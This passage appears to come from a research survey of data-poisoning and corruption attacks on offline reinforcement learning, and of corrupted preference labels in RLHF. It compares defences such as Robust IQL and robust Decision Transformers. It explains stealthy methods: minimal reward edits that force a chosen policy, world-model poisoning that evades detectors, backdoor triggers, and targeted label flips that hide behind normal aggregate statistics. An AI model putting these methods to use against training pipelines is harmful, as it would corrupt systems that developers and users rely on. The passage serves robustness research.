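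The attack is based on the idea that small gaps in coverage multiply over successive steps. If a policy chooses an action twice as often as the dataset does at each of five steps, it follows that sequence up to $2^5$ = 32 times as often. Zhou and colleagues report that changing 1% of the data reduced returns by 83% on average over four tasks, and by 90% when the attacker used a trained network to group the steps. The return of conservative Q-learning on Walker2d fell from 3,132 to 438.

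Missing coverage explains at most part of the harm, because deleting the rare sequences did less harm than rewriting them. Behaviour cloning lost 89% of its return on the hopper, which is surprising because it still had 99% of the data to copy. The changes are also larger than the stated limit of 5% suggests, because the limit is 5% of the largest entry in the state and applies to every coordinate. If a hopper moves at 2 m per second and leans by 0.02 radians, the lean can change by 0.1 radians or more, at least five times its true value.

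### What the benchmark adversary never optimises

An attacker who copies the benchmark procedure must first train an agent on clean data, which requires reading much of the dataset as well as writing to it. Assuming this access is reasonable for an intruder with a stolen database key, but not for a single dishonest contributor. Using EDAC to build the attack may also affect comparisons between learners, because Yang and colleagues also test EDAC as a victim. An attack based on EDAC's value estimates could hurt EDAC more than it hurts IQL. But EDAC also does very badly under random corruption, so the choice of attack can explain only part of its weakness.

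The larger limitation is that the procedure lowers $Q_{\text{ref}}$ one record at a time without predicting what a learner will do with the corrupted dataset. A full adversary would choose all the changes together to minimise the return of the policy trained on the corrupted data, but every step of that search would require a complete training run. A low score under the benchmark attack therefore shows that a learner is fragile, but a high score does not show that it is robust, because a worse dataset with the same $c$ and $m$ may well exist.

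### Steering a learner to a chosen policy

For simple learners, an attacker can solve the full problem exactly, and can even pick the policy that the victim will learn. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the attacker has a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and may change only the rewards. The victim averages the recorded rewards for each state-action pair, counts how often each next state follows, and computes the best policy for the world that these estimates describe. The attacker knows the data and the method, and solves

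$$\min_{\hat{r}} \|\hat{r} - r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{Q}(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge \hat{Q}(s,a) + g \ \text{ for all } s \text{ and all } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s).$$

The attacker looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target action better than every other action, in every state, by a margin $g$. $\hat{Q}$ is the action-value function the victim would calculate from the false rewards.

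Ma and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. There are two states, A and B, and the learner can either stay, for a reward of 1, or move to the other state, for a reward of 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the dataset has one record for each of the four state-action pairs. A learner trained on the clean data always stays, since $Q$ is 10 for staying and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for moving. The attacker wants it to always move, with $Q$ at least 1 higher for moving than for staying.

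The two states are alike, so the attacker can use the same false rewards in both, $x$ for moving and $y$ for staying. Under the target policy both states have the same value $V$, so

$$\hat{Q}(\text{move}) - \hat{Q}(\text{stay}) = (x + 0.9V) - (y + 0.9V) = x - y.$$

This difference is −1 in the true data and has to reach 1, so it must rise by 2. If the attacker measures the change by the square root of the summed squares, the smallest change raises $x$ from 0 to 1 and lowers $y$ from 1 to 0. All four rewards then change by 1, which gives $\sqrt{4}$ = 2. Raising $x$ alone to 2 would give $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83. The sum of the absolute changes is 4 for both solutions, but raising $x$ alone falsifies only two records, so an attacker who fears a check of individual records would prefer it.

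The attacker's problem has a solution against this kind of learner for any target policy and any transition probabilities. The attacker can set the reward to $(1-\gamma)g$ for target actions and $-\gamma g$ for all others. Every state then has value $g$, so where an action leads makes no difference, and in each state the target action has value $g$ while all other actions have value 0. In the example, these rewards are 0.1 and −0.9, which work but change the original rewards more than necessary.

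An attack can succeed with very small changes to the rewards. Ma and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated vehicle on 400 records, altering the rewards so that it drove to a destination of the attacker's choice. The typical change was about 0.04, compared with a typical reward of 5.6. Unlike the learner in the two-state example, this controller can learn only certain policies, so the attacker has to pick a target from among them. No benchmark attack with $m$ = 1 resembles this one, which may change nearly every record, but only slightly. However, the attacker must be able to reproduce the victim's calculations exactly, and the experiments do not include the deep networks used on D4RL.

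### Changing where actions lead

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extends the target-policy attack to transitions. The learner maximises the average reward per step without discounting. The attacker knows the true environment, but all it needs to know about the learner is that it will find the best policy for the false one. Changing rewards always works here too, and the problem is convex, so standard software can find the smallest change that works. Changing transitions is a harder, non-convex problem that sometimes has no solution.

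In the two-state example, moving earns 0 and staying earns 1 wherever the agent is, so a policy of constant moving earns nothing even if the attacker rewrites every next state. False transitions can make a policy look better or worse only when the states differ in value. When they do, Rakhsha and colleagues make the unwanted actions appear to lead to the state with the lowest value under the target policy. This resembles the benchmark attack on next states, but the attacker applies it only to actions that compete with the target. In a simulation with four states, the attack stopped working once the required margin exceeded 0.85.

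The attacker in that work changes either rewards or transitions. A version from later that year, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), lets the attacker change both.

### When false rewards fail

In the two-state example, an attacker can use false rewards to teach the learner any policy, because the learner keeps a separate entry for each state-action pair and the attacker can put any number there. Most practical learners, however, share information between actions. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how this sharing affects what an attacker can do in linear Markov decision processes, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action.

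Their learner gathers its own data over $T$ episodes, and the attacker pays for every reward it falsifies. An attack succeeds if the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes while the total cost grows more slowly than $T$. To find out whether this is possible, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues search for false reward weights, within a size limit, that

- make the target action better than every alternative by a margin $g$ in all states that the target policy visits, and
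- leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged, so that the attacker stops paying once the learner obeys.

They prove that the attack can succeed exactly when the largest achievable $g$ is positive. The calculation is again a convex problem.

A case with one state, two actions and one feature illustrates the principle. Suppose the feature is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the other, and the true weight is 0.8, so the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. If the attacker leaves the target's reward at 0.4, the weight must be 0.8 and the other reward must stay at 0.8. The largest $g$ is then −0.4, and the attack fails. If each action had its own feature, the attacker could lower the other reward to 0, and the target's reward would be higher by 0.4. With the shared feature, the attacker could still make the target look better by faking rewards that imply a negative weight, but it would then have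 to falsify the target's reward in every episode.

This is consistent with the earlier result, because an attacker who edits a finished dataset makes its changes once, may use rewards of any size, and is willing to change the target's rewards. "Robust" is also a limited claim here, since the proof that the attack fails shows only that at least one standard learning algorithm resists it, and others might not.

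Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, after training networks to describe each task by approximately linear features. When the calculation predicted that the attack would succeed, the victim adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases. When it predicted failure, the victim did not adopt that policy in 88% to 93% of cases. But the same robot was vulnerable in some training runs and robust in others, depending on the features the network learned, so anyone relying on this robustness would have to check the features that the learner actually uses.

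### Poisoning a learned world model

Some agents plan ahead with a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They use it to simulate many sequences of actions, then take the first action of the best one. False next states in the training data corrupt these simulations directly. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) attacks such an agent when its owner updates a trained model with 5,000 new records. The attacker may change the next states in 10% of these records.

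Their method, SWAAP, comes closer to optimising the final policy's loss than the benchmark adversary does. In the first stage, the attacker looks for a harmful world model, one that makes an agent plan badly in the real environment but still predicts next states fairly accurately. In the second, the attacker selects the records that disagree most with this model and adjusts their next states until ordinary training on them would push the victim's model towards the harmful one. A penalty keeps each change close in size to the clean model's usual prediction error, so that a false record looks like a real one that the model predicted slightly wrong.

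With a strong penalty, returns on 12 tasks fell by 4% to 25%. In a task where a simulated dog runs, the return dropped from 637 to 478, while the average gap between the data and the clean model's predictions rose only from 5.1% to 5.2%. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, a detector that adds up suspicious errors along a trajectory did no better than chance, but it often detected the attack when Hu and colleagues relaxed the penalty.

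SWAAP's extra planning does more to hide the attack than to increase the damage. On the pushing task, a plain gradient search for low-value next states, with the same objective as the benchmark attack, reduced the return from 1,784 to 1,666, and SWAAP reduced it to 1,641. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, but the plain search raised the gap in the data from 8.0% to 9.8%, while SWAAP barely changed it. A control version of SWAAP, which skips the first stage and aims at randomly altered next states, reduced the return further than either, to 1,476. SWAAP beat this control on ten of the 12 tasks, so the search for a harmful model usually helps, but not reliably.

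Hu and colleagues also address a weakness in the benchmark attacks on states and next states, which leave a true copy of the changed state in the neighbouring record. One variant of SWAAP avoids this mismatch by writing the false state into both records. With 5% of the records changed, it lowered the return of a walking humanoid from 868 to 784, so an attacker can avoid the mismatch and still do some harm.

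The attacker in the main experiments knows the victim's network and changes its internal encoding of each state. An attacker who can edit only sensor readings would have to find readings that produce the desired encoding, and Hu and colleagues have tried this only in a preliminary test.

### Backdoors

Attackers can plant backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a trigger sets off, in robot data as well as in text. In the hopper's dataset, an attacker could select some records, set one sensor reading to an unusual value, replace the action with a harmful torque and raise the reward. The learner would learn to apply that torque at that reading and would otherwise hop normally. Its score in the clean environment would stay high because the trigger never appears there, so the usual test of robustness would miss the attack. The attacker also has to make the trigger appear once the robot is in use.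 Zhou and colleagues consider this demanding because it requires control over both training and testing, but the difficulty depends on the trigger. Putting a sticker in front of a camera is much easier than altering a reading inside the machine. A corruption model for backdoors should therefore specify the trigger, the behaviour it sets off and who can present the trigger, in addition to $c$ and $m$.

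## Choosing which parts of the record to corrupt

The choice of which part of a record to corrupt can affect an agent's score more than the choice between random and adversarial corruption. IQL reaches an average normalised score of 63.3 when Yang and colleagues add random noise to the actions in 30% of the records, but 18.6 when they add the same kind of noise to the next states. Switching from random to adversarial corruption makes a smaller difference, lowering IQL's score, averaged over all four parts of the record, from 43.6 to 33.1. Results from corrupting a single part therefore support claims about that part only.

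### Scores for each part

Yang and colleagues trained each learner for three million steps on the three medium-replay datasets, with one part of the record corrupted at $c$ = 30% and $m$ = 1. They ran every test four times, changing only the random seed. The table shows the learners' scores averaged over the three robots, with the random version of each attack first and the adversarial version second. Robust IQL is their modification of IQL.

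| Learner | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 / 22.9 | 25.7 / 11.6 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 23.7 / 20.5 |
| EDAC | 1.0 / 12.4 | 77.1 / 33.4 | 15.2 / 39.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 23.5 / 21.7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 23.7 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 19.0 | 57.6 / 38.3 | 9.9 / 1.0 | 35.5 / 26.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 51.1 / 50.2 | 20.7 / 13.4 | 60.9 / 56.8 | 51.1 / 50.2 | 46.0 / 42.7 |
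| IQL | 33.5 / 34.4 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 18.6 / 9.3 | 43.6 / 33.1 |
| Robust IQL | 39.4 / 52.2 | 72.7 / 53.8 | 70.5 / 65.0 | 57.6 / 54.0 | 60.0 / 56.2 |

EDAC, the pessimistic method with several Q-networks, looks like the best choice when only random action noise is tested, but with noisy states or next states it does about as badly as an agent that moves at random. Decision Transformer copes well with corrupted states, but it scores lower than plain behaviour cloning when the actions are noisy.

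IQL's resilience seems to come mostly from the way it copies recorded actions. In a test with all four parts of the record corrupted at 10%, Yang and colleagues kept IQL's value learning but trained the policy to choose the action with the highest $Q$, and the score fell almost to zero. Removing the asymmetric regression while keeping the weighted copying lowered the score much less.

### Tests that cannot affect the learner

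Yang and colleagues report that behaviour cloning loses only 13.4% of its clean performance under adversarial corruption, the smallest loss of any learner in their comparison. However, four of the eight tests in its average corrupt rewards or next states. Behaviour cloning uses neither, so its score of 23.8 in those tests is no evidence of robustness. When the two parts of the record that it does use are corrupted, its average is 17.3, more than a quarter lower. With adversarial actions alone, it loses about half of its score.

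Decision Transformer has a milder version of this problem. Its state and next-state tests are the same attack, so its average counts one result twice. Before averaging, an experimenter should list the parts of the record each learner uses and leave out tests that cannot change its score. When learners use different parts, it is easier to compare them one test at a time.

### Adversarial attacks that do less harm

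EDAC averages 15.2 when random numbers replace the rewards and 39.6 when the adversary reverses their sign. It does worse under the random attack because random rewards of up to 30 in either direction produce much larger errors than a reversed sign does. Most of the gap comes from Walker2d, where EDAC scores 4.3 under the random attack and 57.3 under the adversarial one, though the adversarial score varies by 33 points between seeds. Conservative Q-learning does better under the random attack, scoring 57.6 compared with 38.3 under the adversarial one, so larger errors are not worse for every learner.

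The state column is more surprising, because both attacks there can change each coordinate by at most one standard deviation. Decision Transformer does very slightly worse under the adversarial attack, but all the other learners in the table do better, and conservative Q-learning scores twice as high. Yang and colleagues do not explain this. One possibility is that the search pushes many coordinates to their limits and so puts the false states in their own region, which a flexible network can learn to treat separately, whereas uniform noise scatters them among the true states. Measuring how far the false states lie from the nearest true ones would help test this.

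Corrupting actions adversarially does far more harm than corrupting them at random, and IQL's score drops from 63.3 to 31.0. Unlike random errors, adversarial errors don't average out.

Liu and colleagues find the same irregularity in a larger set of tasks. In seven of ten comparisons of average scores on unrepaired data, their adversarial attacks did less damage than their random ones. "Adversarial" describes how someone chose the false values, not how much damage they do, so an experimenter who wants the harsher test has to run both kinds of attack.

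### Why false next states do so much damage

The next state's value usually makes up much more of the Bellman target than the reward does. A hopper that receives a reward of 3 per step forever, with $\gamma$ = 0.99, is in a state worth 300. If a random reward of −30 replaces the 3, the target falls by 33. If a false next state makes the hopper appear to be falling, and the value network assigns that state a value of 0, the target falls by 297.

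Yang and colleagues measured this effect in 2,048 targets from a trained IQL agent. Under dynamics corruption, the distribution of targets had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were far more common than in a normal distribution. Their measure was kurtosis,

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (X_i - \bar{X})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (X_i - \bar{X})^2\right)^2},$$

which is 3 for a normal distribution. The fourth power makes it very sensitive to outliers. If 1% of a set of normally distributed targets have errors of 20 standard deviations in either direction, kurtosis rises from 3 to about 64. False next states raised it sharply in the experiments, and false rewards barely changed it. Datasets with higher kurtosis generally also gave lower scores, though a correlation over a handful of datasets can't show that the tails caused the failures.

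Stronger evidence comes from changing the loss. IQL minimises squared error, so a target that is wrong by 200 pulls on the network 400 times as hard as one that is wrong by 0.5. Robust IQL uses the Huber loss instead:

$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x| \le \delta \\ |x| - \delta/2 & \text{if } |x| > \delta \end{cases}$$

With the Huber loss, an error's influence on the estimate stops growing once the error exceeds the threshold $\delta$. Suppose ten records describe the same state and action, seven with the true target of 300 and three with a false target of 0. Minimizing squared error gives the average, 210, while minimizing the Huber loss with $\delta$ = 1 gives 299.6. This protection fails if most of the records for that state and action are false, which an adversary with a modest overall budget can arrange for a rare state-action pair.

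Adding the Huber loss to IQL considerably improved its scores under dynamics corruption. Yang and colleagues also prove that it recovers the right values as the dataset grows, but the proof assumes that the errors in the targets average zero. Their adversary looks for next states of low value, so its errors are mostly negative and the proof does not cover them. The paper's formula for the loss is correct, but its appendix describes the effect of $\delta$ backwards. A small $\delta$ makes the loss resemble absolute error, and a large one squared error.

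### What the other two changes repair

Robust IQL also normalises the states, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This helps in most tests on corrupted data, perhaps because coordinates with a large range, such as joint speeds, no longer dominate the network's input. Earlier work had found little benefit from normalisation on clean data.

The third change concerns the number of Q-networks. In practice, IQL trains two and uses the lower of their estimates. These estimates tend to differ more on corrupted records, so taking the minimum lowers the value of those records and the policy copies them less. But when the targets have heavy tails, the minimum is often far too low. It is then used to compute the next round of targets, and the estimates keep falling. Under dynamics corruption, IQL did better with one Q-network than with two.

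Robust IQL trains three or five networks and takes a low quantile of their estimates. If five networks estimate 40, 44, 50, 52 and 60, the minimum is 40, the 10% quantile is 41.6 and the 25% quantile is 44. A higher quantile penalises differences between the estimates less and lowers the risk that the estimates will keep falling. Yang and colleagues used the median for the hopper with false next states. They tuned the quantile separately for each robot and attack, so the choice relies on knowing which part of the record is false.

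Removing Robust IQL's changes to IQL one at a time showed that normalisation helped against all four kinds of corruption. The quantile was more useful against false states and actions, and the Huber loss against false rewards and next states. A test that corrupts only one part of the record can therefore make a component look essential or useless. The choice of parts also affects the headline result, because about 60% of Robust IQL's average advantage of 16.4 points over IQL under random corruption comes from the next-state tests.

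### Other datasets, other weak points

Dynamics corruption is the most harmful kind for IQL on medium-replay data at $m$ = 1, but not on the medium-expert datasets, where half the data is expert behaviour. On those datasets, IQL averages 83.5 with random noise in the next states and 55.1 with noise in the states. This is probably because copying actions already works well when so many of them are expert actions, so errors in the value estimates matter less, while noisy states still corrupt the state-action pairs that the learner copies.

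Yang and colleagues also tried four tasks in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. With 20% of the records corrupted, IQL scored 49.0 with false actions, 18.1 with false next states, 5.6 with false rewards and 4.8 with false states. False rewards do far more damage here than in the hopper task, because a false reward of 30 in the middle of the maze far outweighs the real reward at the goal. The four scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used less noise for states and next states after finding that the usual amount was too much for the learners.

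The scale of the corruption can also change which part of the record does more damage when corrupted. On Walker2d and Hopper, Robust IQL averages 64.9 under adversarial action corruption at $m$ = 1, slightly more than the 63.2 it gets with adversarial next states. At $m$ = 2, the action score falls to 15.9, while the next-state score is still 48.0. An experiment that uses only one scale would not show this drop.

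### Good policies from wrong rewards

High scores under reward corruption may be due more to the dataset than to the learner. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Anqi Li and colleagues trained offline learners with rewards that were zero everywhere or the negative of the true ones. The resulting policies still performed well on many benchmark datasets.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of pessimism and biased data. Suppose every reward a hopper receives changes from 3 to −3. An agent that can experiment would soon discover that falling over ends the episode and stops the negative rewards. An offline learner's data mostly shows hoppers that keep going, especially if the better policies produced the longer episodes. The learner is pessimistic about anything outside the data, so it keeps going too, and staying upright is a large part of a hopper's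 task. Li and colleagues call this incentive to remain within the data a "survival instinct".

Pessimism does not protect every learner from every false reward, as EDAC's score of 15.2 shows. But the finding suggests a simple control for any experiment on false rewards, which is to train the same learner on the same data with all rewards set to zero. If it still scores well, the task hardly requires rewards, and success with corrupted ones is weak evidence of robustness. The control is particularly important for safety claims, because a learner that ignores false rewards on such data may also ignore true rewards meant to change its behaviour.

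### Small datasets and sequence models

Robust IQL beats Decision Transformer by 14 points on the full medium-replay datasets under random corruption. Xu and colleagues found that this ranking reverses when data are scarce. They kept 10% of the trajectories for the three walking robots and 1% for three tasks with a robot hand, and added three kitchen tasks whose datasets varied in size. With $c$ = 30% and $m$ = 1, these were the averages over all nine tasks and three corrupted parts (states, actions and rewards):

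| Learner | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| Robust IQL | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 57.8 | 54.3 |

Robust IQL does slightly worse than behaviour cloning under random corruption, although it was the best learner on the larger datasets. The trajectory format may explain part of the change, because each false state corrupts two records. But the format does not affect false actions or rewards, and Robust IQL still scores only 28.0 with false actions and 34.7 with false rewards, so the small datasets and different tasks probably matter more.

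Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) is Xu and colleagues' improved version of Decision Transformer. During training, it randomly switches off 10% to 30% of the numbers in the network's internal description of each input, which keeps the network from relying too much on any one of them. It predicts rewards as well as actions, and weights each prediction by $e^{-\beta x^2}$, where $x$ is the prediction error. With $\beta$ = 1, a record with an error of 0.2 has a weight of 0.96 and one with an error of 2 has a weight of 0.02. When an action or reward in the dataset is very far from the prediction, RDT replaces it with the predicted value.

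RDT improves most on Decision Transformer where Decision Transformer scored lowest. Under adversarial corruption, the average score rises from 22.1 to 45.3 when actions are corrupted, and from 48.4 to 56.0 when states are corrupted. RDT does not correct states, because they have many coordinates and are hard to predict.

Treating a large prediction error as a sign of corruption is risky because a rare but correct action, such as the dataset's only recovery from a stumble, is also hard to predict. RDT might give such an action little weight or overwrite it. The benchmark attacks spread false values over all kinds of records, so they do not test how often this happens. An adversary who corrupts most records of a rare situation could exploit this weakness, since the few remaining true records would look like the outliers.

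### Corrupting every part at once

Real faults often affect several parts of a record, and single-part tests are a poor guide to their combined effect. Yang, Wang and colleagues corrupted all four parts, each at a rate of 30%. With random corruption, IQL averaged 20.8 and Robust IQL 23.3, so Robust IQL's advantage shrank from 16 points in the single-part tests to 2.5. With adversarial corruption on Walker2d, Robust IQL scored lower than plain IQL, at 9.2 against 16.6.

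Their own method, TRACER, averaged 24.5 across the random and adversarial versions, compared with 20.3 for Robust IQL. It learns a distribution of possible returns for each state and action instead of a single value. Records whose distributions have higher entropy, meaning they are more spread out, get less weight in part of the training. Each increase of 1 in entropy reduces a record's weight to 37% of what it was. To check this approach, the researchers compared the entropy of corrupted and clean records in batches containing 32 of each. The corrupted records had the higher average entropy more often as training went on, though the increase was uneven.

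When only one part of the record is false, TRACER has almost no advantage, scoring 61.1 against 60.0 under random corruption and 58.1 against 56.2 under adversarial corruption. A method can therefore be worth using for simultaneous corruption but look unremarkable on the standard test. However, the simultaneous test also affects far more than 30% of the records, because errors occur independently in four parts. To find out whether the combination is harmful in itself, an experimenter would have to lower the rate for each part until only 30% of records are affected.

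A "mixture" of corruptions may not include every part of the record. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) tests a mixture of false states, actions and rewards, but leaves out false next states, the attack against which Robust IQL has its greatest advantage. Under random corruption, averaged over this mixture and a test with false states only, Robust IQL scores 34.0 and plain IQL 34.5.

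Xu and Chen change the optimiser rather than the data or the loss. They use sharpness-aware minimisation, which moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Suppose two sets of weights have losses of 1.0 and 1.1, and a small shift raises these to 5.0 and 1.3. The method favours the second set, which lies in a flatter region. Xu and Chen suspect that corrupted data create narrow minima like the first. They apply the method only to the value network, where it worked best in a preliminary test.

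IQL's average score rose from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption. Robust IQL gained less, rising from 34.0 to 39.5 under random corruption and from 38.2 to 40.1 under adversarial corruption. It got worse in four of its 12 tests, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent. Nearly half of IQL's adversarial gain comes from one test, the hopper with mixed corruption, where the score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 with a standard deviation of 27.9 over three seeds. The method looks promising for IQL, but three seeds are too few to establish how much it helps.

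### Deleting false records or repairing them

Liu and colleagues found that deleting false records often does not restore the score, especially with small datasets. Even when they used their knowledge of the true data to remove every remaining false record, IQL and Robust IQL did less well than on data that the team's own method had repaired.

If 30% of the states in a trajectory file are false, only about half of the records are entirely true. For a sequence model that reads 20 steps at a time, the chance that all 20 states are true is less than one in a thousand. Deleting records with false states removes false information, but it also removes true actions and rewards and breaks up the sequences. Part of the harm from corruption therefore comes from losing the true data that the false entries replaced. An experimenter can measure this part by training on the clean dataset with the same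 records left out, but most papers on corrupted data do not include this comparison.

Liu and colleagues' repair method, ADG, uses two diffusion models in sequence. An ordinary diffusion model trained on corrupted data would learn to reproduce the corruption, so the method adds enough noise to all the records that the original errors hardly matter, and trains the first model to recognise noise above that level. This model examines 11 steps at a time and flags the middle one if it seems corrupted. The second model trains on the unflagged steps, then replaces the flagged ones.

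Any learner can use the repaired data. With random noise in the states, repair raised the average score over 12 datasets from 24.9 to 37.4 for IQL, from 45.0 to 58.3 for Decision Transformer and from 51.9 to 57.8 for RDT. After repair, plain Decision Transformer thus did slightly better than RDT. When states, actions and rewards were all randomly corrupted, however, Decision Transformer reached only 41.0 after repair, while RDT scored 51.8 without it. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that repair lets standard learners beat the robust versions in nearly all cases is therefore too strong for this kind of corruption.

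They also set 30% of the actions to zero, a fault that the usual noise formulas never produce. It resembles a logger that writes 0 when a reading is missing. The average score over the three walking robots fell from 60.2 to 8.3, and repair brought it back to 36.5. Zero is an ordinary torque, so no single entry looks suspicious, but every error shifts the recorded torque towards zero. A learner that averages over similar records would apply about 70% of the right torque, which may be too weak to get the robot moving.

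### Corruption that continues after deployment

A robot with a faulty data logger would keep producing false records after its initial training. He et al. studied this case by corrupting 30% of the offline records. Once the agent began to learn by acting, they also corrupted each newly stored trajectory with a probability of 50%. As in most of the other experiments, they falsified one part of the record at a time.

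They found that corruption gave the policy itself heavy tails, meaning that it assigned small probabilities to many bad actions. The usual offline evaluation hardly reveals this problem, because the agent always takes its most probable action. When the agent explores, it samples from the whole distribution and regularly picks bad actions. Robust IQL, which limits the effect of heavy tails in the training targets, had heavier tails in its policy than plain IQL did.

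RPEX keeps the offline policy fixed and trains a second policy alongside it. It chooses between the actions the two policies propose based on each action's estimated value and an extra term, $(Q - V)/\pi(a|s)$, which most heavily penalises actions that are both worse than average and improbable. An action whose value is 2 below average gets −4 if the policy picks it half of the time, and −200 if the policy picks it 1% of the time. Better-than-average actions get a small, capped bonus.

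The results by corrupted part, averaged over the three robots, are more informative than the overall score:

| Corrupted part | Robust IQL before online training | Robust IQL after | RPEX after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 43.4 | 22.5 | 42.0 |
| Actions | 68.4 | 64.8 | 103.1 |
| Rewards | 66.1 | 69.8 | 91.6 |
| Next states | 55.5 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| Average | 58.4 | 54.9 | 75.2 |

When the actions or rewards are corrupted, continued training with RPEX raises the score substantially. When the next states are corrupted, the gain is modest, and most of it also occurs without RPEX. When the states are corrupted, continued training without RPEX cuts Robust IQL's score by almost half. RPEX only prevents this loss, so the agent would do just as well if it stopped learning after the offline phase.

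## Modelling corrupted human preference labels

The only way to falsify a preference label is to reverse it, so the corruption scale $m$ has no counterpart for these labels. The damage depends on which labels are false, and calculating the damage requires a model of how honest labels arise.

### The Bradley-Terry model

RLHF research usually relies on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden reward, and an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

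$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The probability that an annotator prefers A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers train a reward model by looking for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. If annotators prefer A in 73% of many comparisons, the reward model learns a gap of about 1.

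With a gap of 1, honest annotators therefore pick the worse answer 27% of the time. Those labels are not corrupted, and an experimenter who counts them as corrupted will overestimate the corruption rate $c$, especially on close pairs.

Developers then train the policy in one of two ways. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the language model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the labelled pairs. It treats $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ as the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is a constant.

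### Flips at random

The simplest corruption model flips each label independently with probability $c$, which changes the probability $P$ of a preference to

$$P' = (1-c)P + c(1-P).$$

For a gap of 1.0 and $c$ = 20%, this is 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.64. A reward model trained on these labels learns a gap of ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.57. For any $c$ below 50%, the learned gap is too small but has the right sign.

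Random flips shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. When 20% of labels are flipped, a true gap of 3 appears as 1.22, and no gap can appear larger than ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which makes it harder to distinguish a poor answer from a disastrous one. Smaller gaps also keep the policy closer to the original model, because training weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from it. If developers know the flip rate $c$, they can undo the shrinkage by calculating the true preference probability $P = (P'-c)/(1-2c)$ from the observed probability $P'$.

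### The same flips on fewer prompts

Someone who chooses which labels to flip can do much more harm. The table compares three ways of flipping 20% of the labels in a dataset where every pair has a gap of 1.0 and many people label each pair.

| Flipped labels | Prompts affected | Preference for the better answer there | Apparent gap there | Preference for the better answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
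| None | None | 73% | 1.0 | 73% |
| A random 20% | All | 64% | 0.57 | 64% |
| Every label on a fifth of the prompts | 20% | 27% | −1.0 | 64% |
| Only labels that favour the better answer | 43% | 27% | −1.0 | 53% |

In the third case, the reward model learns to favour the worse answer on a fifth of the prompts. The overall preference for the better answer is 64%, the same as with random flips, so a developer who checks only that figure cannot tell the two cases apart. The attacker in the last row has read the labels and flips only those that favour the better answer. This reverses the preference on more than twice as many prompts, but it also lowers the overall figure to 53%, which is easier to notice.

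Most real datasets have one label per pair, so a reward model has to combine labels from similar prompts. Flips concentrated on certain prompts therefore work only if the model can distinguish those prompts from the rest, for example by topic.

### A separate bias for each label

Bukharin and colleagues put the corruption inside the preference probability. In their model, the probability of the recorded label is

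$$\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}} + \delta_i),$$

where $\delta_i$ is a bias that belongs to label $i$ alone and is zero for most labels. If the recorded favourite is really worse by 1, an honest annotator would choose it 27% of the time, but a bias of 3 raises this to 88%. The biases may have any cause, including malice. Bukharin and colleagues estimate them together with the rewards and add a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$, so that the method assigns a bias only to labels that fit badly.

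The penalty limits how much any label can influence the rewards. In ordinary training, a label pulls the estimated reward gap towards itself with a strength of one minus the label's probability under the current model. A label that contradicts a gap of 1 pulls with strength 0.73, and one that contradicts a gap of 5 pulls with strength 0.99. With the bias term, no label's strength exceeds $\lambda$, so at $\lambda$ = 0.4 both drop to 0.4. The Huber loss limits the influence of wrong Bellman targets in much the same way.

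Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards stay about as accurate as with clean data if there are no more false labels than separate rewards to learn. With a constant corruption rate, a large enough dataset has too many false labels to meet this condition. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that the best estimate of every bias is zero, which reduces the method to ordinary reward training. It therefore shows that a few outliers do little harm to ordinary training, and evidence for the correction has to come from experiments.

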